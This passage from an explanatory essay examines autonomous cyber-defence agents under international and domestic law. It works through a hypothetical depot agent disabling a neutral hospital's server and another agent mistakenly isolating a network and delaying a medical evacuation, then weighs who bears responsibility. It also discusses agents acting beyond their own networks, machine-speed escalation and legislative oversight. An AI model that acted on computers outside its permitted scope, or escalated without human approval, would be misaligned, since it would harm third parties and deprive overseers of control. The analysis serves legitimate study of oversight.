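| Only effects above some threshold do | Germany, Canada, New Zealand | Probably no violation | Probably a violation if it disrupts care |
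| Sovereignty is not a separate rule | United Kingdom | No violation | No violation unless it amounts to force or coercion |

China also counts unauthorised entry as a violation, particularly if it damages infrastructure or undermines the state's exclusive rights. The United States leaned towards the British view in 2017 but has since moved away from it. According to Haataja, few states would object if the depot's system only read the hospital's logs, because most tolerate espionage.

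A machine could easily apply the strictest position, because it would only have to find out which country the server was in and then stay out. To apply the threshold position, it would have to predict how a shutdown would affect the hospital. It might measure how many messages the server sends, but it could not tell from the volume of traffic that a surgeon was waiting for one of them. Under this position, a shutdown with serious enough effects violates sovereignty even if the state did not expect them.

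### Non-intervention and the use of force

A state breaks the rule against intervention if it coerces another state over something that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Experts disagree about what counts as coercion. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its contributors required an act designed to make the other state behave against its will, while a minority thought it enough to deprive that state of control over the matter.

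Coercion requires intent, and the depot's army is not trying to change any of the neutral country's policies. Disabling the server would therefore probably not be intervention, even if it caused more disruption than anyone expected. The relevant intention is that of the state that designed and deployed the system, so the system itself does not have to assess intent. The answer would be different if the army disabled hospitals to pressure their government into policing its networks.

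The ban on the use of force is stricter. Many states decide whether a cyber operation breaks it by comparing the operation's scale and effects with those of a physical attack. Shutting down a server for an hour would hardly qualify, but it might if patients died because doctors lacked their test results. Haataja concludes that a state can also break this ban by accident, for instance through a programming error. To predict such deaths, the system would need information about how ill the patients were, which is not available on the depot's network.

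### Countermeasures

An intrusion that would normally be unlawful may be legally excused as a countermeasure, which is a breach of an obligation that a state commits in response to another state's breach, in order to make that state comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The countermeasure must target the state that broke the law, be proportionate and not involve force. It should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must normally call on the other to stop first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

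The hospital's country has broken no obligation, as far as anyone knows. If another government is behind the attack, the depot's state could take countermeasures against that government, but this would not excuse violating the sovereignty of the hospital's country. If the attackers are criminals working for themselves, there may be no state to take countermeasures against.

The duty of due diligence may offer a way round this. Yamaguchi notes that a fair number of states accept this duty, under which a government may be at fault if it knows that an attack is coming from its territory and does not take suitable steps to stop it. How far the duty applies to cyber operations is still disputed. At 02:00 the neutral government knows nothing about the hospital's server. Somebody would have to tell it and give it a chance to act, so an automatic reply within seconds could not rely on this argument.

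A machine acting in seconds also cannot determine legal attribution, meaning whether an act counts as a state's own, because this may depend on who instructed or controlled the hackers. Ministers could make that judgement in advance. For example, they might conclude that a hostile state was already in breach because of an earlier attack, and let software disable listed servers belonging to that state. The software would then only have to match a server to the list, which should never include a neutral hospital.

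### Necessity

The plea of necessity fits the hospital case better because it does not require the other country to have done anything wrong. Under this plea, a state may breach an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A panel of experts advising the Japanese government thought necessity would be easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures. Germany holds that necessity may permit active responses to a cyber attack even when the conditions for countermeasures or self-defence are not met.

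Because a state could easily abuse such a plea, its conditions are strict. The Dutch government says that mere inconvenience is not enough, but that a total loss of internet access or a severe shock to financial markets might be. Germany and the Czech Republic would include the failure of critical infrastructure. A depot losing its fuel orders for a morning would probably not meet the conditions in peacetime. Ministers could draw up a list of essential military systems beforehand, and software could check whether the attacked system was on it.

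The danger must also be imminent. For malware that has not yet done any harm, Yamaguchi argues that detection is not enough if nobody knows what the malware does or what triggers it. But he thinks the danger can count as imminent if the malware regularly contacts its control server, so that the attacker could activate it at any moment. Software can detect regular contact quite well, but has more trouble working out what the malware would do.

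The hardest condition for the depot to meet is that disabling the server must be the only way to stop the wiping. The depot can block the hospital's traffic in under a second, which may be enough. A machine could test this better than a lawyer, by blocking the traffic and checking whether the wiping stops. Malware that has already received its instructions may carry on without the server, but then shutting the server down would not help either. A state with better defences on its own network can therefore claim less often that it had to act on someone else's.

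A state also cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, so an army that ignored a well-known flaw for a year would have a weak case. The system could check this in its patching records. The Commission's articles also require that the response not seriously impair an essential interest of the other country. Treating hospital patients is surely such an interest, and the depot's system has no way to weigh it against a convoy.

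### Self-defence

A state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defence if the force is necessary and proportionate. Most states count only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, although the United States counts every unlawful use of force. Britain has given the example of a cyber operation against air traffic control that brings down an airliner. New Zealand's example is a cyber operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling, causing serious damage and loss of life. Wiping a depot's office computers falls far short of an armed attack, although using the same malware against an air-defence system during a crisis might not.

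Haataja works through the decisions that an automatic system would have to make. His imaginary system, Chaos, protects state A's networks from state B. When blocking fails, it traces the attack and disrupts the computers behind it. To act in self-defence, Chaos would have to:

- attribute the attack to state B, both technically and legally;
- decide that the damage, injury or death amounted to an armed attack;
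- establish that neither blocking nor diplomacy would stop it;
- keep its own response proportionate.

Engineers could turn some of this into thresholds. But states call something an armed attack partly for political and strategic reasons, and Haataja doubts that anyone can code those. Still, he thinks that if Chaos could do all this and its state had authorised it, its response could in principle be lawful.

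The hospital is a harder case than Chaos because the server is in neither state A nor state B. Some governments, including that of the United States, claim a right to act in another country that is unwilling or unable to stop an attack from its territory. Many others reject this claim. Even governments that accept it would have to find out whether the neutral country was unwilling or unable, and nobody has asked that country yet.

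Speed matters most if a state is allowed to act before an attack happens. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, argued that a state may defend itself when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to do so. He mentioned a cyber attack that someone could launch "in a split second" and that might kill many people. A human decision might come too late in such a case, but an autonomous system would also have the least evidence to act on, because it would have to infer another government's intentions from software that had not yet done anything. Haataja calls automatic action of this kind extremely problematic, and adds that deleting the malware from the state's own systems may remove the need for force.

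### Japan's law

On 16 May 2025 Japan's parliament passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. They let police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, enter and neutralise servers used in attacks, including servers abroad. The laws are meant for attacks that fall short of armed attack, so Japan would justify its actions as countermeasures or on grounds of necessity.

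Under the bill that Japan's Cabinet Secretariat published in February 2025, the head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary knowledge and skill. If these officers find hostile traffic or malware, and serious harm to life, health or property is likely unless someone acts urgently, they can order the administrator of the server involved to remove the malware or do it themselves. They may do only what is normally necessary to prevent the harm, and must not needlessly disrupt legitimate business. Only officers of the national agency may act on a server that is not known to be in Japan.

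Japan's military can neutralise an attack in two main situations. It can protect its own computers, and those of American forces in Japan if they ask for help. To protect other important systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure, it needs an order from the prime minister. For such an order, the attack must come from abroad and be highly organised, the likely damage must threaten national safety, and the military's special skills or information must be indispensable. The police authorities must also request the operation or agree to it. The prime minister specifies the measures and how long they may last, and soldiers carry them out jointly with police.

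If the depot were Japanese, a soldier guarding its network would have to take these steps before touching the hospital's server:

1. Establish that serious harm is likely and that the need is urgent.
2. Consult the foreign minister, through the defence minister.
3. Submit the result of that consultation to an independent committee and obtain its approval.

Afterwards, the soldier would normally have to inform the hospital, unless that would hinder efforts to prevent the harm or nobody could locate the administrator.

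In an emergency, the soldier can skip the committee if the server is already sending traffic that could seriously disrupt the depot's computers, or if there is some other special reason why approval cannot wait. The committee reviews the action afterwards and can recommend changes. The bill contains no such exception for consulting the foreign minister. A machine therefore could not lawfully disable the hospital's server within seconds unless the minister had already agreed to that kind of action, and the bill does not clearly provide for blanket agreement. Yamaguchi recommends preparing graded response plans for many scenarios, which would at least make the consultation quicker.

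Japan has brought in only part of the scheme. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) reported that the powers to enter and neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026. Infrastructure operators had to start reporting incidents the same day. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the powers to collect and use communications data start only on 23 November 2027. Yamaguchi expects that data to help identify attackers. So for more than a year, Japan can disable foreign servers without one of the main sources it meant to use to identify who is behind them.

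Japan Press Weekly, published by the Japanese Communist Party, objects that police can neutralise a server without a court warrant. The FBI obtained a warrant for the routers, but an American warrant would not have settled sovereignty abroad, which may be one reason the FBI left foreign routers alone. Japan's committee could become a good substitute for a judge, but it is too new to have a public record, and in emergencies it reviews a case only after the server has been neutralised.

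### The case for automatic action abroad

Blocking does not always work. If an attacker sends ten times as much traffic as the depot's connection can carry, the line fills before the traffic reaches the firewall, and legitimate messages are lost. Stopping the traffic at its source would clear the line, but the depot's internet provider could often filter it without entering anyone's server.

Blocking also protects only the network that does it. Attackers use the same servers against many victims, so disabling a server can protect others. Yamaguchi argues that it also wastes the money and time the attacker spent preparing. Some Japanese politicians want to go further. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起* (2026) reports that Yuichiro Tamaki, an opposition party leader, said in October that the new scheme might already be obsolete because attackers' AI works without restrictions.

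But speed matters less here than it seems. Yamaguchi emphasises that attackers need a long time to study the target, set up relay servers and spread through the network. A state that finds a hijacked server during this preparation may have days to consult ministers and telephone the hospital. If it finds the server only when the wiping starts, blocking is still the fastest response.

The earlier rule for confidence thresholds makes the comparison clearer. The wards lose their results whether or not the attack is real, so a shutdown is worth the risk only if p, the probability of a real attack, exceeds C/L, the harm from the shutdown divided by the loss from the attack. But the depot can also block the traffic. If blocking already prevents 95% of the loss, a shutdown adds at most the remaining 5%, and the condition becomes

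p > C/(0.05 × L), that is, p > 20C/L.

Since p cannot exceed 1, the shutdown can be worthwhile only if the attack would do more than twenty times as much harm as the shutdown. The depot can estimate L but has no reliable way to estimate C, which other people bear.

The case for automatic action is strongest when a flood of traffic or a spreading attack threatens many lives, blocking has failed, and the server's owner or government has agreed in advance to let others clean it. Consent removes the sovereignty problem. Allied states could agree, for instance, that each other's systems may delete a named piece of malware from certain types of router. They could also do the testing and notification beforehand, which would leave much less for the software to decide.

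### Escalation

Haataja warns that automatic replies could escalate a conflict at machine speed. If the depot's system disabled the hospital's server, a similar system in the neutral country could correctly identify this as a foreign attack and disable a server at the depot in return. If each reply took two seconds and the depot's analyst opened the first alert after ten minutes, the two systems could exchange 300 attacks before anyone looked, without either malfunctioning.

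A designer can prevent this loop by allowing one reply and then requiring a person's approval, but that does not limit what the other side does. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre compares the danger to the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no authority can impose a halt on hostile states.

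Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that governments mostly showed restraint. This may be partly because officials had time to consider whether a reply was worthwhile, and an automatic system removes that time. There is no comparable public record of two automatic systems retaliating against each other, so the size of that risk is unknown.

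The risk of escalation also depends on how the other state interprets a neutralisation. Japan's government told parliament that its measures would not damage servers or seriously affect their normal functions, and so would not escalate a situation. But a senior government figure quoted by TV Asahi compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases. A foreign government that discovers Japanese forces have accessed a server at one of its hospitals could believe either description.

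### Keeping automatic action at home

CSET's vision of autonomous cyber-defence left out action beyond the defended network, and the NATO design described earlier restricted destructive acts to the agent's own computer. A simple version of this limit would let software block, isolate and repair on its own network, while people decided whether to act on any other computer. In the hospital case, the system would block the server, save the evidence and draft a message to the hospital and its government. An officer could then ask for its removal or start a procedure like Japan's.

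If blocking fails, this limit means the attack can continue while the software waits for a person, as under any rule that requires such a wait. Other victims of the same server also remain exposed until someone cleans it. These drawbacks seem acceptable in most cases, because the alternative is to let a machine harm strangers under legal tests that it mostly cannot apply.

The boundary of the network is also stricter than international law requires. A state may generally use autonomous software against a criminal's computer inside its own territory without violating another state's rights, although its domestic law may require a warrant. A private company would usually lack the legal permission to do the same. A warship's computers remain part of the navy's network even when the ship is off a foreign coast, and Haataja considers it lawful to defend them there. The network boundary is more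 practical than a territorial one because a deployer can keep an inventory of its own machines, and software can check a target against it in milliseconds.

When states send software onto computers they do not own, Haataja suggests limiting how long it runs and how far it spreads, for example by making it erase itself after a set period or confining it to chosen systems. These limits would reduce the damage from a mistake but would not improve the choice of target.

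An inventory also helps to show where defence ends. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that US Army Cyber Command circulated to possible contractors for a project called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through adversaries' computer systems by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Defenders also speak of neutralising threats, but these agents would start from a target on someone else's network, whether or not the Army's own had been attacked.

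## Who is responsible when a military system does harm

A defensive system that never leaves its own network can still hurt someone. In a hypothetical case, an agent guards a logistics network that assigns an army's helicopters and fuel. At 02:02 a contractor's routine update starts copying itself from machine to machine, as a worm (malware that spreads by itself) would. The agent puts the probability of an attack at 93%, above its 90% threshold for isolating such a network, so it cuts the network off, as its permissions allow. At 02:05 medics at a forward post request a helicopter for a soldier with a leg wound, but the request doesn't arrive. They telephone at 02:20, and the operator on duty takes until 02:50 to confirm that the update is harmless and reconnect the network. The helicopter leaves 45 minutes late, and surgeons have to amputate a leg they could otherwise have saved.

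The agent did not malfunction. Even a well-calibrated agent is wrong about 7% of the time when it acts at 93% confidence. The commander had approved its settings in the spring, when the network handled only spare parts. Medics began using the network in the summer, but nobody updated the inventory the agent relies on.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers would conclude that nobody is responsible for the lost leg. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause harms for which no one can fairly answer, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Applied to the evacuation, their reasoning runs as follows:

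1. A person is responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
2. Nobody could foresee or control the isolation of this network.
3. A machine cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias starts from how people normally divide responsibility for a machine between its user and its manufacturer. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users can control a machine because its operating manual describes what it will do, but no manual can describe everything a machine will do once it has learned from its surroundings. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong.

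The delayed evacuation is a similar case with much higher stakes. A system that usually serves its users well failed one of them, though no one intended it.

### What the commander could foresee

People are often responsible for harm even when they could not have predicted exactly when it would happen or who would suffer it. A driver who speeds past a school every morning is to blame for hitting a child, even though the driver could not have known which child would step into the road. Similarly, the fact that nobody could have known the agent would isolate this network at 02:02 on this night does not by itself rule out human responsibility.

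The commander could have foreseen this kind of harm in the same way. Suppose the agent isolates 60 networks a year and is wrong about one in ten, which makes 12 mistakes in two years. Suppose also that each mistake has a one-in-twelve chance of holding up a medical request. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one delayed evacuation in two years is

1 − (11/12)¹² ≈ 0.65, or about 65%.

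A staff officer could have made a rough version of this estimate by asking each unit what it used the networks for.

Matthias argued that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help to assign responsibility, because any of them could still make an error. He is right that an error rate can't identify who is to blame for a particular mistake. But a commander can use it to judge the risk of switching the agent on, and a person can be responsible for accepting a risk. Two commanders who approve the same settings with the same information take the same risk, even if only one of them has a wounded soldier waiting that night.

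Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery. An officer who orders long-range fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the reasoning fails when a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the choice without determining it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do. He therefore thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer for everything the weapon does.

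The agent in the evacuation case is closer to artillery than to a child soldier. It chose one of a few permitted actions, against a listed target, at a threshold the commander had set. The problem was that the commander lacked a fact about the network, which the medical unit could have supplied.

The claim that nobody could foresee the harm is more plausible if the agent had retrained itself the week before and begun to mistake updates for worms, and its tests had shown no sign of this. Matthias was writing about systems like this, which make errors as part of learning. But letting an agent retrain on a live network is also a choice. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without disclosing its dangers, but replies that there may have been no safer lift to sell. The army did have safer options, such as requiring approval before the agent isolated whole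 networks or giving the medics a second way to request a helicopter.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Alternatively, someone could volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous system does. A general, for example, might sign such an agreement before a cyber-defence agent is deployed.

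This would give the soldier's family a named person who owes them an explanation, and the general might examine the agent more carefully before signing. It also removes some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because the general consented. It works less well for assigning blame, since a general who took every reasonable precaution does not become guilty by signing a form. An army might also be tempted to let the general resign and leave the inventory unchanged.

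### Could the machine be responsible?

Sparrow argues that holding a machine responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and that punishment has to make it suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if the robot's suffering could move people to sympathy, and if they would feel they had wronged it should it prove innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would then matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots instead of soldiers.

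The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow's conclusion seems right for the agent in this case, though not everyone shares his view of punishment. Retraining the agent may prevent the next mistake, but nobody would regard that as justice for the soldier.

The argument is still incomplete, because it considers only people and machines and not the army as an organisation. The medical unit knew that it was using the network for helicopter requests. The network staff may have known that the agent sometimes mistook updates for worms, and the commander knew the threshold. Perhaps none of them knew enough alone to foresee the delay, but together they did. An organisation that fails to bring such facts together can be responsible even if none of its members deserves much blame.

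### From weapons to software that rarely kills

Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion than Matthias. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so it is unethical to use weapons when no one can be responsible for what they do. He writes that killing an enemy without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin.

Little of this applies to the evacuation. Nobody decided to hurt the soldier, who was on the army's own side. Sparrow also allows for accidents. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties they cause, and software that isolates computers typically causes no casualties. His later argument, that autonomous weapons fail to respect enemy combatants, applies even less. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that widely accepted weapons are no different, but both arguments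 concern how to treat people one is trying to kill.

Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. This part of his case does apply here, because a soldier who has lost a leg has much the same claim, whether or not the software was a weapon.

Matthias's argument covers harms of every size, so it applies equally to defensive software. He also argues that when no one is at fault, society bears the loss through taxes or insurance. For example, nobody blames a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Sharing the loss this way may be acceptable when the harm is an hour of lost office work, but a soldier who loses a leg will first want to know whether someone could have prevented it.

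### The state

Lawyers can find someone to hold responsible more easily than philosophers can, because the law can hold the state responsible as a body. Samuli Haataja sets out the rules of legal attribution in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state. An army is an organ, so the decisions of the people who bought, programmed and deployed the agent all count as the state's, even though the agent's software determined when it acted.

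Under Article 7, an organ's conduct also counts as the state's act when it exceeds its authority or breaks its instructions. In the *Caire* case of 1929, Mexican officers killed a Frenchman after failing to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible, even if the officers had disobeyed orders, because they had used their uniforms and barracks. If an operator had secretly lowered the agent's threshold to 60% to save work, the isolation would likewise be the state's act. The exception is purely private conduct, such as using the agent to disable a rival of the operator's family business. Haataja thinks even this might look official to the victim if it came from military servers.

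He also considers what would happen if a state made software a legal person. He argues that the state would still be responsible, because people created and programmed the software on its behalf, and that it could not escape responsibility by declaring that the software had acted for itself.

An act attributed to a state is wrongful, however, only if it also breaches an international obligation. Haataja explains that intention matters only if the obligation requires it. Here the army isolated its own network and the injured soldier was its own, so no other country's sovereignty was at stake. The most relevant obligation is probably in the First Geneva Convention, which requires parties to a conflict to take all possible measures, without delay, to collect the wounded and ensure their care. If the army had left its medics with no other way to request a helicopter, it might have breached this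 duty. A delay caused by a mistake probably would not be a breach if the army had taken sensible precautions.

This may do little to help the soldier. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* bars service members from suing the government for injuries connected with their service, so an American soldier would rely on medical care and disability benefits. If the soldier came from an allied army, the ally might also have no claim, because NATO's 1951 agreement on the status of forces waives claims between members for the injury or death of service members on official duty.

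### The commander

A commander can be guilty of a war crime by committing one or by failing to stop subordinates who do. Neither applies in the evacuation case because there was no crime. An army that disconnects its own computers by mistake has not attacked anybody, and the commander did not want to delay the helicopter.

Suppose a similar agent worked on enemy networks, mistook a field hospital's system for a military one and disabled it, and patients died. To convict the commander of deliberately attacking the hospital, a court would need proof of intent or something close to it. Abhimanyu George Jain, also writing in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, suggests that judges sometimes infer intent when a person must have known what would happen. A commander who knew that one strike in ten would hit the wrong system would not normally meet that test for the strike on the hospital.

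Prosecutors might therefore turn to command responsibility. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, in a chapter of the same book, explain its elements in the statute of the International Criminal Court:

- The commander had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes or were about to.
- The commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.
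- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

The doctrine of command responsibility was developed for human subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a software agent can also count as a subordinate, because it works within the same system of orders, supervision and correction as soldiers do. A commander who can adjust, stop or withdraw the agent may have effective control of it, but may lose that control by sending it into a closed network where no signal can reach it. However, most war crimes require a guilty mind, which software lacks, so it is hard to say which crime the subordinate committed.

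The knowledge requirement is the other obstacle. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a commander "had reason to know", meaning had information that gave notice of crimes. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the tribunal's appeal judgment in the *Blaškić* case, which rejected negligence as a basis for guilt and held that knowing of just any risk, however low, was not enough. By that standard, a commander who knew only the agent's general error rate would probably not be convicted.

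The International Criminal Court's phrase "should have known" sets a stricter standard for commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias read it as a duty to find out. Evidence that a commander should have known about the danger to the hospital could include an exercise in which the agent confused civilian and military networks, a security company's published report of a defect, or the commander's failure to install an available update that distinguished the networks better. Not understanding the technology is no defence. But the court asks only what a reasonable commander would have known, and a reasonable commander cannot predict everything an adaptive agent will do.

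In the weeks before an agent does harm, the commander can still test it, give it a list of protected targets or decide not to use it. Those weeks matter more than the seconds before the act, when an agent acting at machine speed may produce no warning at all, as Malik and colleagues object. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a reasonable commander might not deploy an agent whose behaviour they could neither control nor reliably predict.

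The commander in the evacuation case faces a much less dramatic inquiry, into whether anyone had the job of reviewing the agent's permissions when units changed how they used the network. If the commander never assigned that job, they bear some of the blame, and the army can reprimand or remove them without alleging a crime. If they assigned it and an officer neglected it, that officer bears most of the blame. If the commander who approved the settings in the spring had handed over to someone else by the autumn, the successor should have checked what they were inheriting.

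### The operator

The evacuation request was delayed for 45 minutes, from 02:05 to 02:50. For the first 15 minutes, no one on the network side knew that anyone was hurt. The agent had isolated the network within a second, before the operator could intervene. Blaming the operator for those minutes would be like blaming the technician who lost the vehicle on Mars.

The other 30 minutes are different because, after the medics telephoned at 02:20, the operator knew that the isolation might be seriously harming someone. The operator had good reason to check the update before reconnecting, since a real worm could have spread to the helicopters' own systems. But the operator could have telephoned the request to the helicopter crew first, which would have taken a minute or two. In the American armed forces, neglecting a known duty is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice.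 Whether the operator committed it depends mainly on the procedure for the night watch. If the procedure required operators to forward urgent requests by telephone, the operator failed to follow it. If it covered only the network, the fault lies more with whoever wrote it.

An operator can also make the opposite mistake by trusting the agent's assessment and leaving the network off until morning. Automation bias helps explain that mistake, but an operator who had the medics on the phone would find it hard to excuse.

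### The developer

Two suppliers are involved. One built the agent, and the other sent out the update that set it off.

Sparrow's account of programmers fits the agent's developer well. If the developer warned the army that the agent sometimes mistook updates for worms, the army took on that risk by deploying it. If the developer knew and said nothing, or tested carelessly, it shares the blame. The update's supplier may also share the blame if its contract required it to announce updates and it didn't, because the network staff then had no chance to tell the agent to expect the update.

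Developers are rarely criminally liable. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, programmers in the chain of command usually lack effective control, because they don't decide when or against what to use the agent. Outside programmers who write its operating scenarios might share control with the commander, but even then they could be guilty only if there were a crime.

American law restricts civil claims for negligence or defective products when the equipment is military. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew of. This rule is hard to apply to an agent that develops its own behaviour, because the government may have specified what it wanted without approving precise specifications for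 how the agent would decide.

### War torts

Because individuals will often escape criminal liability, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states be held responsible for serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to pay compensation. Crootof argued that these weapons may do things that look like war crimes although no person acted intentionally or recklessly. Malik and colleagues describe her proposal as replacing individual responsibility with state responsibility. In a 2022 article, Crootof proposed that states also pay for civilian harm in armed conflict when the act that caused it was lawful.

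The hospital variation shows the appeal of the idea. The patients' families would have to show that the agent had disabled the hospital's system and that patients had died as a result. They wouldn't need to prove what anyone was thinking, which is close to impossible when a machine made the relevant choice in less than a second. A government that paid for every such mistake would also have a reason to buy better software, just as employers made factories safer when accidents began to cost them money.

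There are good objections to requiring states to pay compensation. A rich state might choose to pay rather than take more care. Payment can also replace an inquiry, so that an officer who ignored a warning stays in post. And if a state had to pay for mistaken actions but not for attacks it failed to stop, commanders might set their agents' thresholds for action too high. The hardest problem is political, since no treaty creates such a scheme and the states with the most advanced systems would probably pay the most.

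War torts would not help the wounded soldier, because the 2016 version requires a serious violation of the law of war and the 2022 version compensates civilians. Military disability benefits already give soldiers something similar without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. They provide money but no explanation of why the helicopter was late.

### What legislatures can find out

A democratic army also answers to the public, mostly through the legislature. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, argues that autonomous cyber systems will weaken this check. Legislators may not know that a system exists or understand how it works. The US Congress struggled for months to obtain a classified presidential memorandum on how the government approves offensive cyber operations. Even specialists can fail to understand a complex system. In 2013, American intelligence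 officials said a telephone surveillance programme had broken court rules because it was complex and the NSA lacked a shared understanding of it.

Speed makes this worse, because a system that acts in seconds leaves no time to consult anyone about a particular operation. American law requires the military to report certain cyber operations to Congress's defence committees within 48 hours, including those with a medium or high probability of retaliation or collateral effects. But Deeks points out that two automatic systems could escalate a dispute well before then. Investigating afterwards is also harder, because a cyber exchange has no battlefield for journalists to visit.

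She also sees an opportunity for diplomats, civilian lawyers and legislators to influence an agent's rules, since engineers have to build them in advance. She suggests that legislatures decide where autonomous tools may operate, require hard stops on escalation, and appoint independent experts with security clearance to review the results. If the software is transparent, auditing its decisions may be easier than auditing a person's.

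Deeks is mainly concerned with systems that act outside their own networks. She thinks purely defensive ones are unlikely to intrude on a legislature's powers, because most constitutions let the government repel attacks without the legislature's approval. That is a sound point about who may authorise the agent in the evacuation case, but it doesn't settle who should be told about the soldier's leg. For that, it is more useful to consider her broader suggestion that legislatures should require reports on which autonomous systems the armed forces use and what effects they have.

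### A 72-hour notice and the objection from secrecy

Malik and colleagues proposed a formal duty for the government to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber system for offensive use that might affect civilian infrastructure. In the notice, the government would confirm that officials had identified who was deploying and commanding the system and had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate, and would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee would have access to classified information, could question the reviewers in private and would publish a censored summary.

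They then checked whether six existing oversight bodies could legally receive such a notice. Five have some access to secret material, but at most one could legally receive the notice.

| Oversight body | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | It cannot examine an operation unless the prime minister agrees that it is no longer under way |
| United States: congressional intelligence committees | They can hear about covert action in advance, but military cyber operations go to other committees |
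| India: Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to secret briefings |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France: parliamentary delegation on intelligence | The law withholds current operations and the instructions behind them |
| Australia: joint committee on intelligence and security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

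The pattern makes sense as a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets with these bodies if the bodies did not interfere in current operations. Malik and colleagues propose adapting a Canadian rule that lets a minister block a review of a current operation but requires the minister to give reasons and lift the block once the operation ends. They would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start.

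The main objection to the proposal is that a leaked notice might warn the target or reveal how the system works. Malik and colleagues reply that the committee would receive only the review's conclusions, without the intelligence behind them, and that such committees already handle comparable material in private. This answers only part of the objection, because a list of targets is among the most sensitive information about any operation. Letting the minister postpone the committee's review would not help if the notice itself leaked. Giving the notice to very few people would reduce the risk, and American law already allows this for some covert action, with only eight members of Congress briefed at first.

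A government could also evade the duty by never formally deciding that a system met the conditions for notification. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this and would tie the duty to authorisation. They describe American reporting on military cyber operations as a quarterly summary, but they overlook the 48-hour reports that Deeks discusses. The United States is therefore closer to their proposal than they suggest, although it requires those reports only after certain operations, not when it authorises a system.

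The proposal excludes defensive systems to avoid discouraging their use, so the delayed evacuation would never trigger a notice. A legislature could instead ask for yearly totals of mistaken isolations, the time taken to reverse them and any injuries that followed. An enemy would learn very little from these totals, so secrecy is a much weaker objection here than for offensive operations.

### What is settled about the evacuation, and what is not

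The law is clear that the isolation was the state's act, that no one committed a war crime, and that the state could be responsible without any guilty individual. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal traced the error to failures in the targeting process and did not recommend prosecuting the pilots or senior leaders. Jain cites the bombing as a breach that criminal law was the wrong tool to address. In his view, when harm comes from poor training or a flawed system, the absence of a guilty person is often a sign that responsibility belongs to the state.

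It is less certain that the state did anything unlawful to the soldier. That depends on whether a 45-minute delay can breach the duty to care for the wounded, and on how else the medics could have requested a helicopter. Lawyers also disagree about whether an agent can be a subordinate under the law of command responsibility, though that matters only when there is a crime.

Blame depends on who should have updated the inventory, what the agent's developer disclosed and what the night watch's procedure was. An investigation could establish these facts. If the army kept good records, it could probably name several people who each made a small mistake. If it did not, its poor record-keeping would have created a real gap in responsibility.

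## What the law lets a civil organisation's system do

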